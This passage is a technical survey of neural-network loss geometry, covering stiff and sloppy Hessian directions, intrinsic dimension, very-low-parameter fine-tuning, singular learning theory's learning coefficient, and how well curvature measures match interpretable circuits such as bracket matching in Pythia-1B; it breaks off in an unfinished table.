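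Later experiments support this. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the stiff part of the update and the rest separately, and found that training speed depended heavily on the size of the rest and hardly at all on the size of the stiff part. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average the copies.

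These experiments have two limits. First, the "bulk" contains every direction below the top k, including the 11th stiffest in a ten-class network, so the experiments show that the top k directions are not enough, but not that the sloppiest ones matter. Second, Song and colleagues started Bulk-SGD only after ordinary training had dealt with the stiff directions. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used Bulk-SGD from the first step. Bulk-SGD often matched or beat SGD's accuracy, but it frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

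### Oscillation across a valley

A large gradient can coexist with almost no progress if the loss has the shape of a steep-sided valley with a gently sloping floor. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two parameters:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

The stiff direction is x, with eigenvalue 1,000, and the sloppy one is y, with eigenvalue 1. To imitate random batches, each SGD step uses the gradient of one of two losses chosen at random, L + 100xy or L − 100xy, which average to L.

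With a learning rate of 0.0001, a step along the exact gradient shrinks x by 10% and y by 0.01%. After 100 steps, x has almost vanished, while y has shrunk by only 1%. From then on, the gradient points along y. With SGD, each step also pushes x by 0.01y in one direction or the other, so x keeps fluctuating with a typical size of about 0.023y. This distance is small, but the slope along x is so steep that the gradient's x component is typically about 23 times its y component.

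At the point (0.01, 0.5), for example, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length lies along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Dom-SGD would leave y at 0.5, so the loss could never fall below 0.125.

Song and colleagues found the same behaviour in a real network. When they switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset, the gradient's alignment with the stiff span quickly vanished, and it returned when they switched back. The two methods nevertheless followed nearly the same path through weight space. Batch noise also affected the gradients that Gur-Ari and colleagues computed on the full training set, because it had already pushed the weights up the side of the valley, where the full gradient points mostly back down.

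A large learning rate can cause oscillation even without noise. A gradient step multiplies the displacement along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue for that direction. If λ is close to 2/η, this factor is close to −1, and each step moves the weights from one side of the valley to the other. In a network trained on the full dataset with η = 0.1, the largest eigenvalue rose to about 2/η = 20 and stayed there. The gradient again lay mostly in the stiff span, and removing that part of it again failed to slow training.

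The stiff directions still affect training, because they limit how large a step can be before the loss diverges. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that movement along them helps determine how sharp the loss becomes, even though it does little to lower the loss.

### How much improvement is left in the tail?

The valley suggests a better measure than the size of the gradient. If the loss is quadratic near the current weights, and gᵢ is the gradient's component along the i-th eigenvector, then moving to the lowest point along that eigenvector lowers the loss by gᵢ²/(2λᵢ). The excess loss, which is the current loss L minus the minimum L* of the quadratic, is the sum over all directions:

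L − L* = Σᵢ gᵢ² / (2λᵢ)

Dividing by λᵢ corrects for steepness. In the two-parameter example, this gives 10²/2000 = 0.05 for x and 0.5²/2 = 0.125 for y, as before.

Meterez and colleagues estimated these terms for their 150-million-weight language model at the end of training. They started the Lanczos method from the gradient instead of a random vector and used matrices that include Adam's rescaling. They then fitted a power law with gᵢ²/λᵢ proportional to i^(−β). In the part of the tail they could resolve, β was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian.

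When β is above 1, the first few terms make up most of the sum. If β is below 1, the sum keeps growing with more directions, so most of the improvement comes from directions far down the list. The table shows this for ten million directions that follow the power law exactly. The cutoff of 8,192 is roughly where the head of the model's spectrum ends.

| β | Share of excess loss in the first 8,192 directions | Share in the first million |
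|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 40% |
| 1.5, for comparison | 99% | Almost 100% |

The gradient is far more concentrated in the first directions than the excess loss is. Its squared components fall as i^(−α−β), where α is the exponent of the eigenvalues. With α = 0.96 and β = 0.15, the first 8,192 directions would contain about 77% of the gradient's squared length but only 0.2% of the excess loss. The same spectrum can therefore produce both the gradient alignment that Gur-Ari and colleagues saw and the failure of Dom-SGD.

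These shares are only illustrations, like the earlier ones for idealized spectra. The Hessian figures are also less reliable than the Gauss-Newton ones, because a quadratic has no minimum along directions with negative eigenvalues.

The quadratic approximation holds up well late in training. Starting from the final weights, Meterez and colleagues trained on the Gauss-Newton quadratic instead of the real loss. The quadratic predicted the further fall in the loss to within 10% for a stretch 5.8% to 10% as long as the original training run, depending on the batch size. Early in training it failed almost at once, so the formula cannot show where the first, fastest learning happens.

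### Random subspaces and intrinsic dimension

Other experiments seem to show that a few directions are enough. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks in random subspaces. They wrote the D weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and v is a list of d numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. They increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and called that value the intrinsic dimension. For a digit classifier with 199,210 weights, it was about 750. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, it varied by a factor of only 1.33. The threshold matters, however. Matching a well-tuned network's full performance sometimes took nearly as many dimensions as there were weights.

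Their toy example shows what the intrinsic dimension measures. A model has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The parameters in the first group must add up to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave a flat 990-dimensional set of solutions. A random subspace almost always meets that set if it has at least ten dimensions, and almost never if it has fewer. The intrinsic dimension is therefore ten, which is the codimension of the solution set (1,000 − 990).

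Now suppose the loss weights the ten constraints unequally, so that an error in the first counts a million times as much as the same error in the tenth. The eigenvalues then spread over six orders of magnitude, but the solutions are the same and the intrinsic dimension is still ten. Training along the three stiffest directions would satisfy three constraints and leave the errors in the other seven unchanged.

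*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It defines the intrinsic dimension of a set as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set with probability one. An invertible linear change of coordinates can make stiff directions sloppy and sloppy ones stiff, but it leaves this number unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the intrinsic dimension which directions are stiff.

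A random subspace can succeed where the stiff span fails because it overlaps slightly with every direction. On average, a random 750-dimensional subspace of the digit classifier's weight space captures 0.4% of the squared length of any given direction, stiff or sloppy. Training can adjust many constraints at once by moving the weights far enough within this subspace. The stiff span is perpendicular to all the other eigenvectors, so training within it cannot move the weights along them.

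Subspaces chosen from training runs can be smaller still. Song and colleagues cite an experiment in which an eight-layer image classifier trained in 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Those dimensions were the main directions of the path the weights had taken in earlier training. In the two-parameter valley, the main direction of the path is close to y, the sloppy direction.

### Fine-tuning with very few parameters

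Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, needs even fewer dimensions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied Li and colleagues' method to RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights. With 207 adjustable numbers, the model reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences mean the same. A similar task with about 100 times as many examples took 774. The required number fell as a model's original training went on and was generally lower for larger models.

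Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. By training 13 parameters, they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 120 parameters, the model reached 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

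The size of the gain depends on the baseline, since the original model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in another table in the same paper. Across the six mathematics tests in that table, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to perform as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be in the model, so that training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems before.

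*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that good solutions to many tasks lie densely around the weights of a well-trained model. If good solutions are that dense, many different small subspaces will contain one, whatever the curvature along those subspaces.

Small overlap with the usual fine-tuning directions also doesn't reliably predict that training will fail. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) calculates that 8,192 individual weights of a 1.28-billion-weight model capture only about 0.0006% of the subspace in which fine-tuning operates, and concludes that training so few weights must work poorly. But a random 8,192-dimensional subspace would capture the same fraction on average, and fine-tuning works well in such subspaces, so the poor results must have another cause.

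The 13 directions in Morris and colleagues' experiment are only partly random. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two pairs of input and output patterns that each weight matrix amplifies most (its top singular directions), mixes them using fixed random matrices, and trains only the mixing coefficients, which different layers can share. These patterns describe how a matrix transforms its input and are not eigenvectors of the Hessian. A matrix can strongly amplify a pattern even when the loss is insensitive to changes in that direction.

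Unrestricted reinforcement learning appears to move the weights in directions other than the stiff ones. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions of the weight matrices and moves through regions of low curvature, while supervised fine-tuning changes the principal directions. TinyLoRA's success shows that its small subspace contains a good solution, but ordinary training can reach good solutions by a different route.

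## What does singular learning theory add to the eigenvalues?

An eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction at a single point. If it is zero, the loss may be exactly flat in that direction or may rise more slowly than a parabola, and the eigenvalue doesn't distinguish between the two. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, instead measures how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as we require a better fit.

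### Where the quadratic picture fails

If the loss is quadratic near a minimum, the parameter settings with excess loss below ε fill an ellipsoid. Its half-width along a direction with eigenvalue μ is √(2ε/μ), so the ellipsoid gets longer in that direction as μ shrinks and is infinitely long when μ is zero.

The same problem affects a standard formula for weighing a model's fit against its complexity. For n data points and d parameters, the Laplace approximation gives a total cost of

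nL + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H

where L is the loss at the minimum and det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. One zero eigenvalue makes the last term minus infinity. Leaving the zeros out of both d and the product repairs the formula if those directions are exactly flat, but not in general. The losses u² + v⁴ and u², for example, have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. If the excess loss may not exceed 0.0001, the first loss keeps v within 0.1 of zero, while the second leaves v free.

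Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix never has a zero eigenvalue. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a minimum whose excess loss is below ε. As ε shrinks, Watanabe's theory gives

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted this law to a single minimum in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and named the exponent λ the local learning coefficient. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, halving an already small ε adds λ bits to the number needed to specify a setting.

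The table works through four simple losses, with each parameter limited to values between −1 and 1.

| Excess loss | Volume below ε | λ | m | Half the number of nonzero eigenvalues at the origin | Factor by which the volume shrinks as ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | πε | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| (u + v)² | About 4√ε | ½ | 1 | ½ | 100 |
| u⁴ | 2ε^¼ | ¼ | 1 | 0 | 10 |
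| u²v² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | ½ | 2 | 0 | 55 |

The loss u² + v² belongs to a regular model. When such a model has d parameters, each half-width is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. For (u + v)², changes in u and v can cancel, so the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The loss u⁴ rises so slowly that its one parameter adds only half as much to λ as a regular parameter does. For u²v², the good settings form a cross along the two axes. At a distance u from the centre, v can be as large as √ε/u, and adding up these widths produces the logarithm.

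The cross can arise in very simple networks. If the two-weight model had to produce a product of 0 instead of 1, its loss would be ½w₁²w₂². *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with a built-in backup. The output is a + b − ab, and both parameters are 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. If a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v, the squared error is u²v².

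Ji and colleagues prove that λ is half the number of independent directions that affect the predictions, if that number is the same throughout a small neighbourhood. This is why the eigenvalues and the coefficient agree in the first two rows of the table. For u²v², the number is zero at the centre of the cross but one elsewhere on its arms, so the eigenvalues at the centre are misleading.

The coefficient also avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the minimum can stretch or squeeze volumes only by a bounded factor, which changes c but not λ. In the two-weight model, λ = ½ wherever the product of the weights is 1, even though the stiff eigenvalue varies among those points.

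But the coefficient cannot detect sloppiness, because stretching does not change it. The six copies of the two-weight model have λ = 3 whether their eigenvalues span five decades or all equal 2. The coefficient depends on how many directions the data would eventually determine and how the loss rises along them, not on how stiff each direction is.

### Counting directions with limited data

The volume law describes the limit as ε goes to zero, which in practice means unlimited data. To see what happens before that limit, we can draw random weights near the trained ones. The probability of a displacement u from the trained weights is proportional to exp(−τK(u)) times a Gaussian with standard deviation r, where K is the excess loss. τ stands in for the amount of data, and r limits how far the draws can move. Let q be τ times the average excess loss of the draws. If the volume law holds where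 the draws lie, q approaches λ as τ grows.

For a quadratic loss, the directions are independent. Along a direction with eigenvalue μ, the draws have variance 1/(τμ + 1/r²), and the average excess loss is half of μ times that variance. Adding up the directions gives

q = ½ Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

A direction contributes almost ½ to q if its eigenvalue is far above 1/(τr²), and almost nothing if its eigenvalue is far below that. So q is half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

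The table gives q for three models with four parameters each.

| Eigenvalues | τr² = 10 | 10³ | 10⁵ | 10⁷ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (exactly flat) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

At τr² = 10³, the sloppy model and the exactly redundant one have the same count. Only more data can distinguish them, because each hundredfold increase in τr² adds another half to the sloppy model's count until all its directions are counted. The growth-factor model's eigenvalues span more than 16 decades, so τr² would have to rise by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ between counting the stiffest direction and the sloppiest. No realistic amount of data would bring the count to its limit.

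Counts for a real network behave similarly. Ji and colleagues estimated a Fisher spectrum for each of the 144 components of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, using text in which the model has to match brackets. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position on its own. Between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, q grew as the 0.6th power of τr², or about fourfold for every tenfold increase in τr², and was still growing at the end of that range.

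This is faster than the steady additions that evenly spaced eigenvalues would produce. A power-law spectrum with an exponent of about 1.7 would give the same growth. The spectrum of Meterez and colleagues' language model had a flatter tail, with an exponent of 0.96, but they measured a whole network on ordinary web text, so the two results need not agree.

### Learning capacity

One can also estimate an effective number of parameters without looking at the weights at all. Let U(N) be a model's test loss after training on N examples. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, define the learning capacity as

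C(N) = −N² dU/dN

For Bayesian learning, singular learning theory predicts that the test loss exceeds its limit by about λ/N when N is large. The slope of U is then −λ/N², so C equals λ. For instance, if a model has a capacity of 5,000 at 50,000 examples, its test loss should be about 0.1 above the limit, and doubling the data should halve this gap.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks at each sample size, using resampled datasets, cross-validation and different random starts. They then fitted a smooth curve to the test losses and differentiated it.

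| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Capacity as share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet (convolutional) | Handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent network | Wikipedia text | 13.5 million | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
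| LSTM (recurrent) | Wikipedia text | 14.0 million | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

A regular model's capacity is half its number of parameters, so a capacity of 5,805 corresponds to about 11,600 well-determined directions. That is a small share of the weights but still many directions. The estimates for digits are very uncertain.

The capacity depends strongly on the data. The fully connected network had a capacity of 1,117 on artificial inputs whose correlation eigenvalues fell gently, but only 70 on inputs whose eigenvalues fell 200 times as steeply on a logarithmic scale. This fits Yang and colleagues' account, in which sloppy data leave fewer directions for training to determine.

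For most networks, Chen and colleagues report that the capacity levels off at large sample sizes, with AllCNN and the LSTM as exceptions. The evidence for this plateau, which seems to contradict the steadily rising count, is weak. Their main method fits an S-shaped curve, which has to level off, and the image experiments covered only sample sizes from 200 to 50,000. A polynomial fit gave similar values, but slow growth is hard to detect over such a narrow range. When they instead estimated the capacity by randomly sampling the weights, the estimate was larger, and on CIFAR-10 it did not level off.

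For the fully connected network, the capacity closely tracked the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that falls as the sample grows, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For LeNet the correlation was only 0.2, although the two numbers were of the same order of magnitude.

### Estimating the coefficient by Langevin sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient by disturbing the trained weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises:

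λ̂ = nβ [average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights]

Here n is the number of training examples, and theory recommends β = 1/log n. This is the quantity q from above, with τ = nβ. To obtain the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take a small step down the gradient of a random batch, add a pull back towards the starting point, and add random noise. A number γ, equal to 1/r², sets the strength of the pull.
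3. Repeat this until the loss stops rising, and discard the steps up to that point.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps and apply the formula.

The best test of the method uses deep linear networks, because their learning coefficients are known exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with roughly a thousand to 100 million weights, and estimated coefficients close to the true values. Each run took 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and they kept only the last tenth.

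This check isn't available for ordinary networks, and the runs are often much shorter. Some of Lau and colleagues' runs on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, took 3,000 very small steps. If the loss were quadratic, a direction with eigenvalue 1 would have reached about 93% of its final contribution by then, but one with eigenvalue 0.01 only about 3%. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also warns that Langevin estimates need many passes through the data to settle.

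The settings used for large language models are even further from the theoretical limit. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated coefficients for the Pythia family with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and only 100 or 200 steps. These settings give τr² = 0.1, so by the quadratic formula a direction with eigenvalue 10 contributes 0.25 and one with eigenvalue 0.01 contributes 0.0005. Such an estimate mostly measures stiffness and does not count every direction that the data constrain. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and Urdshals and colleagues list these values as unrealistic. They treat the estimates as useful for comparing stages of one model's training, not as true values.

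It is also unclear how far the samples should move. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a pull weak enough to let the samples cover the region around the minimum but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring minima. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, it outweighed the loss, so the samples no longer reflected the shape of the valley.

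They therefore changed one component at a time and kept only draws that barely altered the predictions. One condition was that the divergence from the original predictions could not exceed 0.02. In this region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At τr² = 10⁴, the first correction beyond the quadratic changed q by a median of 0.03%. For these components and this task, a properly local estimate therefore adds almost no information beyond the Fisher eigenvalues. Singular behaviour might appear at a much finer resolution, or when several components change together.

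### Stages of training and the roles of attention heads

The estimated coefficient can show how networks differ or change, even if its absolute value is doubtful. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (the share of each update that carries over to the next), using five random seeds for each setting. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower coefficients and higher test accuracy. These differences could not have been seen in the training loss, which reached zero in most runs.

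The theory also gives a reason to expect learning in stages. Bayesian learning favors the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately nL + λ log n for n examples, loss L and learning coefficient λ. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The simple solution has the lower free energy up to about 43,000 examples, after which learning should switch abruptly to the complex one.

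Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, so the theory does not guarantee that such switches happen during ordinary training. But Lau and colleagues describe a toy network whose loss fell in steps while the coefficient rose in steps. They also report that Hoogland and colleagues used the estimated coefficient to detect transitions in transformer language models as the models developed in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve later predictions.

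Wang and colleagues study parts of a network with a refined coefficient, which lets one component's weights vary and holds the rest fixed. According to Ji and colleagues, this coefficient separates the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms researchers already know. Some of the same researchers have since worked on a related measure called susceptibility. Ji and colleagues compared their measurements with a circuit in Pythia-1B.

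The coefficients of a model's parts do not always add up to the coefficient of the whole. For the loss (u + v)², each parameter has a coefficient of ½ on its own, and the two together also have ½, because they control the same output. For u²v², each parameter on its own has a coefficient of zero at the origin, but together they have ½. An attention head with a backup could therefore look unconstrained when measured alone, even though the pair matters. Freezing the other parameters can also create a singularity. The loss (y + x²)² has a coefficient of ½, but fixing y at zero turns it into x⁴, which has a coefficient of ¼.

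### Compressibility

A lower coefficient should make a model easier to describe. Imagine a sender who transmits a dataset by first sending a model and then the data, encoded with that model's probabilities. Parameter settings that give nearly the same predictions can share one code word, so a solution that occupies a large volume needs only a short one. With n data points, distinguishing models whose divergence is much less than 1/n is not worth the extra bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a code for which the extra length is

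λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

up to a bounded amount. Their proof assumes independent data that the model can represent exactly. For a million data points, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500 and needs about 10,000 extra bits. A singular model of the same size with λ = 50 needs about 1,000.

They then tested whether the estimated coefficient predicts how well real models withstand compression. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They rounded all the weights in each saved version to evenly spaced values and looked for the coarsest spacing that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

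Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer spacing, and so more intervals. Over part of training, this relationship was almost linear, with a straight line explaining at least 98% of the variation for each model. Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the coefficient rose, but for the largest model the relationship flattened late in training. Removing attention heads at random gave curves too irregular to compare.

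The straight-line fits are weaker evidence than they look. They leave out some saved versions, and both quantities generally rise during training, so plotting the number of intervals against the training step gives similar curves. The theory also predicts a different relationship, in which the number of bits per weight (the logarithm of the number of intervals) is approximately (λ/d) log₂(1/ε). With λ = 500, d = 14 million weights and ε = 0.5, this is about 0.00004 bits per weight, far too few to store a working model.

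That formula compares only volumes, but a cube can have a smaller volume than a long, thin valley and still not fit inside it. Rounding disturbs the weights in every direction, including the stiff ones, and small rounding errors raise the loss roughly in proportion to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. At τr² = 0.1, the estimated coefficient is also roughly proportional to that sum, unless many eigenvalues are close to 10 or above. Stiffness alone could therefore produce much of the correlation. To help separate the two explanations, one could check whether the coefficient predicts compressibility better than the sum of the eigenvalues does.

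### What a low coefficient leaves open

In both singular learning theory and sloppy-model theory, the number of weights overstates how much the data determine. The theories differ on directions whose eigenvalues are tiny but not zero. Sloppy-model theory treats such a direction as nearly irrelevant at the available precision, whereas the learning coefficient counts it in full, because enough data would eventually determine it. The spectrum or the finite count q is usually more informative for judging how a trained network behaves under realistic changes. The learning coefficient is more useful where the loss is not quadratic, or where exact redundancy would make the Laplace formula fail.

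Neither the coefficient nor the count measures how much a component contributes. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output sθ with unit noise, where the trained value of θ is 1. The coefficient is ½ for every positive s, but setting θ to zero changes the predictions by a divergence of s²/2, which can be any positive number. The eigenvalue is s², so it does reflect the size of this change.

A low coefficient does not imply a readable mechanism either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter that blends a simple function f₁ with a random lookup table f₂:

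f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

If f₁ is the correct answer, w must be 1, the loss rises as a parabola around that value, and λ is ½. If the lookup table is correct, w must be 0, the loss rises only as w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16. The lookup table has a much lower coefficient, although its shortest description is a list of all its entries. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, because a network's weights act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They think the coefficient might therefore track simplicity more closely in real networks, but leave that question for future work.

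## Do stiff directions match mechanisms that people can explain?

Researchers know what some of the stiffest directions mean. In image classifiers, they correspond to contrasts between classes, such as cats against dogs. In the 150-million-weight language model, they lie mostly in the layer that scores each possible next token. But knowing how the network's answers change along these directions doesn't by itself explain the mechanism that computes those answers.

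### Editing a classifier along its stiffest directions

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, used class directions to even out a classifier's mistakes. Their ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.6 million weights, got 84.9% of CIFAR-10 test images right, but only 68.6% of the cats and 69.0% of the dogs. Its Hessian had eight eigenvalues between 20 and 829, against a median of 0.013 for the rest. They edited the weights along these eight directions and a ninth, which theory predicts for ten classes but whose estimated eigenvalue was about zero. Each round had three steps:

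1. Move the weights slightly forwards and backwards along each direction, and record how the accuracy for each class changes.
2. Find the combination of moves that should help the weakest classes most, without costing any strong class more than one percentage point.
3. Apply it, then recompute the directions.

After eight successful rounds, accuracy on images not used to choose the edits had risen by 7.5 points for cats and 5.9 for dogs. It had fallen by 6.5 points for horses and by 0.2 points overall. The stiffest direction helped cats, frogs and dogs but hurt planes and horses. Other directions helped cats and hurt dogs, or the reverse, so accuracy for one of these two classes often rose in a round when it fell for the other.

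Vigna and Bontemps conclude that the information that separates the classes is concentrated in nine directions. As evidence, they moved the weights a distance of 2.0 along a random path perpendicular to all nine, and the accuracy for each class stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value. This is a weak test because a random path in 23.6 million dimensions hardly overlaps with any particular direction, so the path would have looked harmless even if it had not avoided the nine. The eight large eigenvalues add up to about 2,306, so by the quadratic formula their directions would have added only about 0.0002 to the loss on a random path that did not avoid them.

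Another of their experiments counts against the conclusion. They trained the edited network further on the full training set, removing the part of each gradient that lay along the nine directions. Accuracy on cats still fell from 76.1% to 71.0%, and the standard deviation across classes rose from 5.5 to 7.5 points, so the training undid much of the edit. They attribute this to the stiff directions rotating, since they recomputed them only once per pass through the data.

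The directions also depend on the sample. Directions estimated from 128 images differed by an average of 24 degrees from those estimated from 512. With 100 classes instead of ten, editing along 45 directions reduced the spread between classes by only 1.6%.

The edits show that some stiff directions control the balance between classes. They do not show which features the network uses to tell a cat from a dog, or which layers compute those features. The output directions of a language model have the same limitation, because a direction that raises the score of "Paris" is compatible with any mechanism for predicting that word.

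### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested whether stiffness can at least show where a mechanism is. They chose bracket matching, a task with a known algorithm. After the string "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". A program can solve this by adding each opening bracket to a list, called a stack, and removing the latest one when it closes. With four types of bracket, Pythia-1B ranked the correct closing bracket first about 60% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are also legal there.

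They identified the circuit using only interventions, not the geometry of the loss. They set the output of each of the 144 components to zero, one at a time, then restored components to a damaged model until it regained 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. After further tests, they assigned 26 components to five stages, which encode the token, update the stack, identify the required bracket type, turn it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. As a check, they deleted the 24-dimensional part of the components' output that represents the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it between 58% and 63%.

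They then compared the effect of removing each component with its estimated learning coefficient, a measure of local geometry. At the end of training, the rank correlation between the two was 0.64 across the 144 components. On natural text containing brackets, it was only 0.16. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for natural text, but that does not explain the lower correlation, which can be calculated without knowing the circuit.

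They also compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints. They measured all 154 of the model's checkpoints, using six to choose their settings and the other 148 to calculate the correlations. The table gives median correlations after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

| Measure of a component's geometry | Correlation with the effect of removing that component | Correlation with the median effect across all components |
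|---|---|---|
| Total stiffness (half the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of stiff directions (q at τr² = 10⁶) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.51 was positive for 97% of the components, but most of it reflects a trend across the whole model. A component's total stiffness correlated almost as strongly with the median effect as with the effect of removing that component. Some of the relationship was specific to the component, since pairing its stiffness with the effect of removing another component, chosen at random, reduced the correlation to 0.26.

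The trend is shared partly because a component's stiffness depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues attributed 44% of the changes in total stiffness to later parts of the network, 35% to earlier parts and 21% to the component's own weights.

The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because sensitivity to scaling measures the effect of a slight change in a component's output, and removing the component is an extreme case of the same change. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for this sensitivity, total stiffness had almost no remaining association with the effect of removal.

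Counting stiff directions worked fairly well for the 118 components outside the circuit, with a correlation of 0.47, but the correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by stiffening along directions already counted. For example, if an eigenvalue rises from 0.001 to 0.01 with τr² at 10⁶, its contribution to q rises only from 0.4995 to 0.49995, although a small step along that direction changes the predictions ten times as much. A count can therefore help show when a component acquires new constraints, but it misses the growth of a circuit that has already formed.

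Stiffness is also harder to match to mechanisms when parts of a network can replace one another. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly do this, so removing all eight together does far more damage than the sum of the separate removals. Changes in the heads' summed stiffness had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the separate effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

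These results concern one model and mainly one artificial task. They also compare totals for components that each have millions of weights, so a high correlation would not show that any particular eigenvector updates the stack or performs another step of the algorithm.

### Why an eigenvector need not be a mechanism

Stiff directions may not match mechanisms, because eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix are always perpendicular and the directions of mechanisms need not be. Suppose a model has two weights, and its predictions depend on two quantities, one that increases along (1, 0) and one that increases along (0.6, 0.8). If both matter equally, the Fisher matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvectors, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), match neither of the original directions. Moving along the first raises both quantities, and moving along the second raises one and lowers the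 other.

Even perpendicular mechanisms can mix when their eigenvalues are close together. Let each of two weights control one mechanism, with a slight coupling ε between them:

F = [ s₁  ε ; ε  s₂ ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the stiffnesses of the two mechanisms, and the semicolon separates the rows.

| s₁ | s₂ | ε | Stiffest eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
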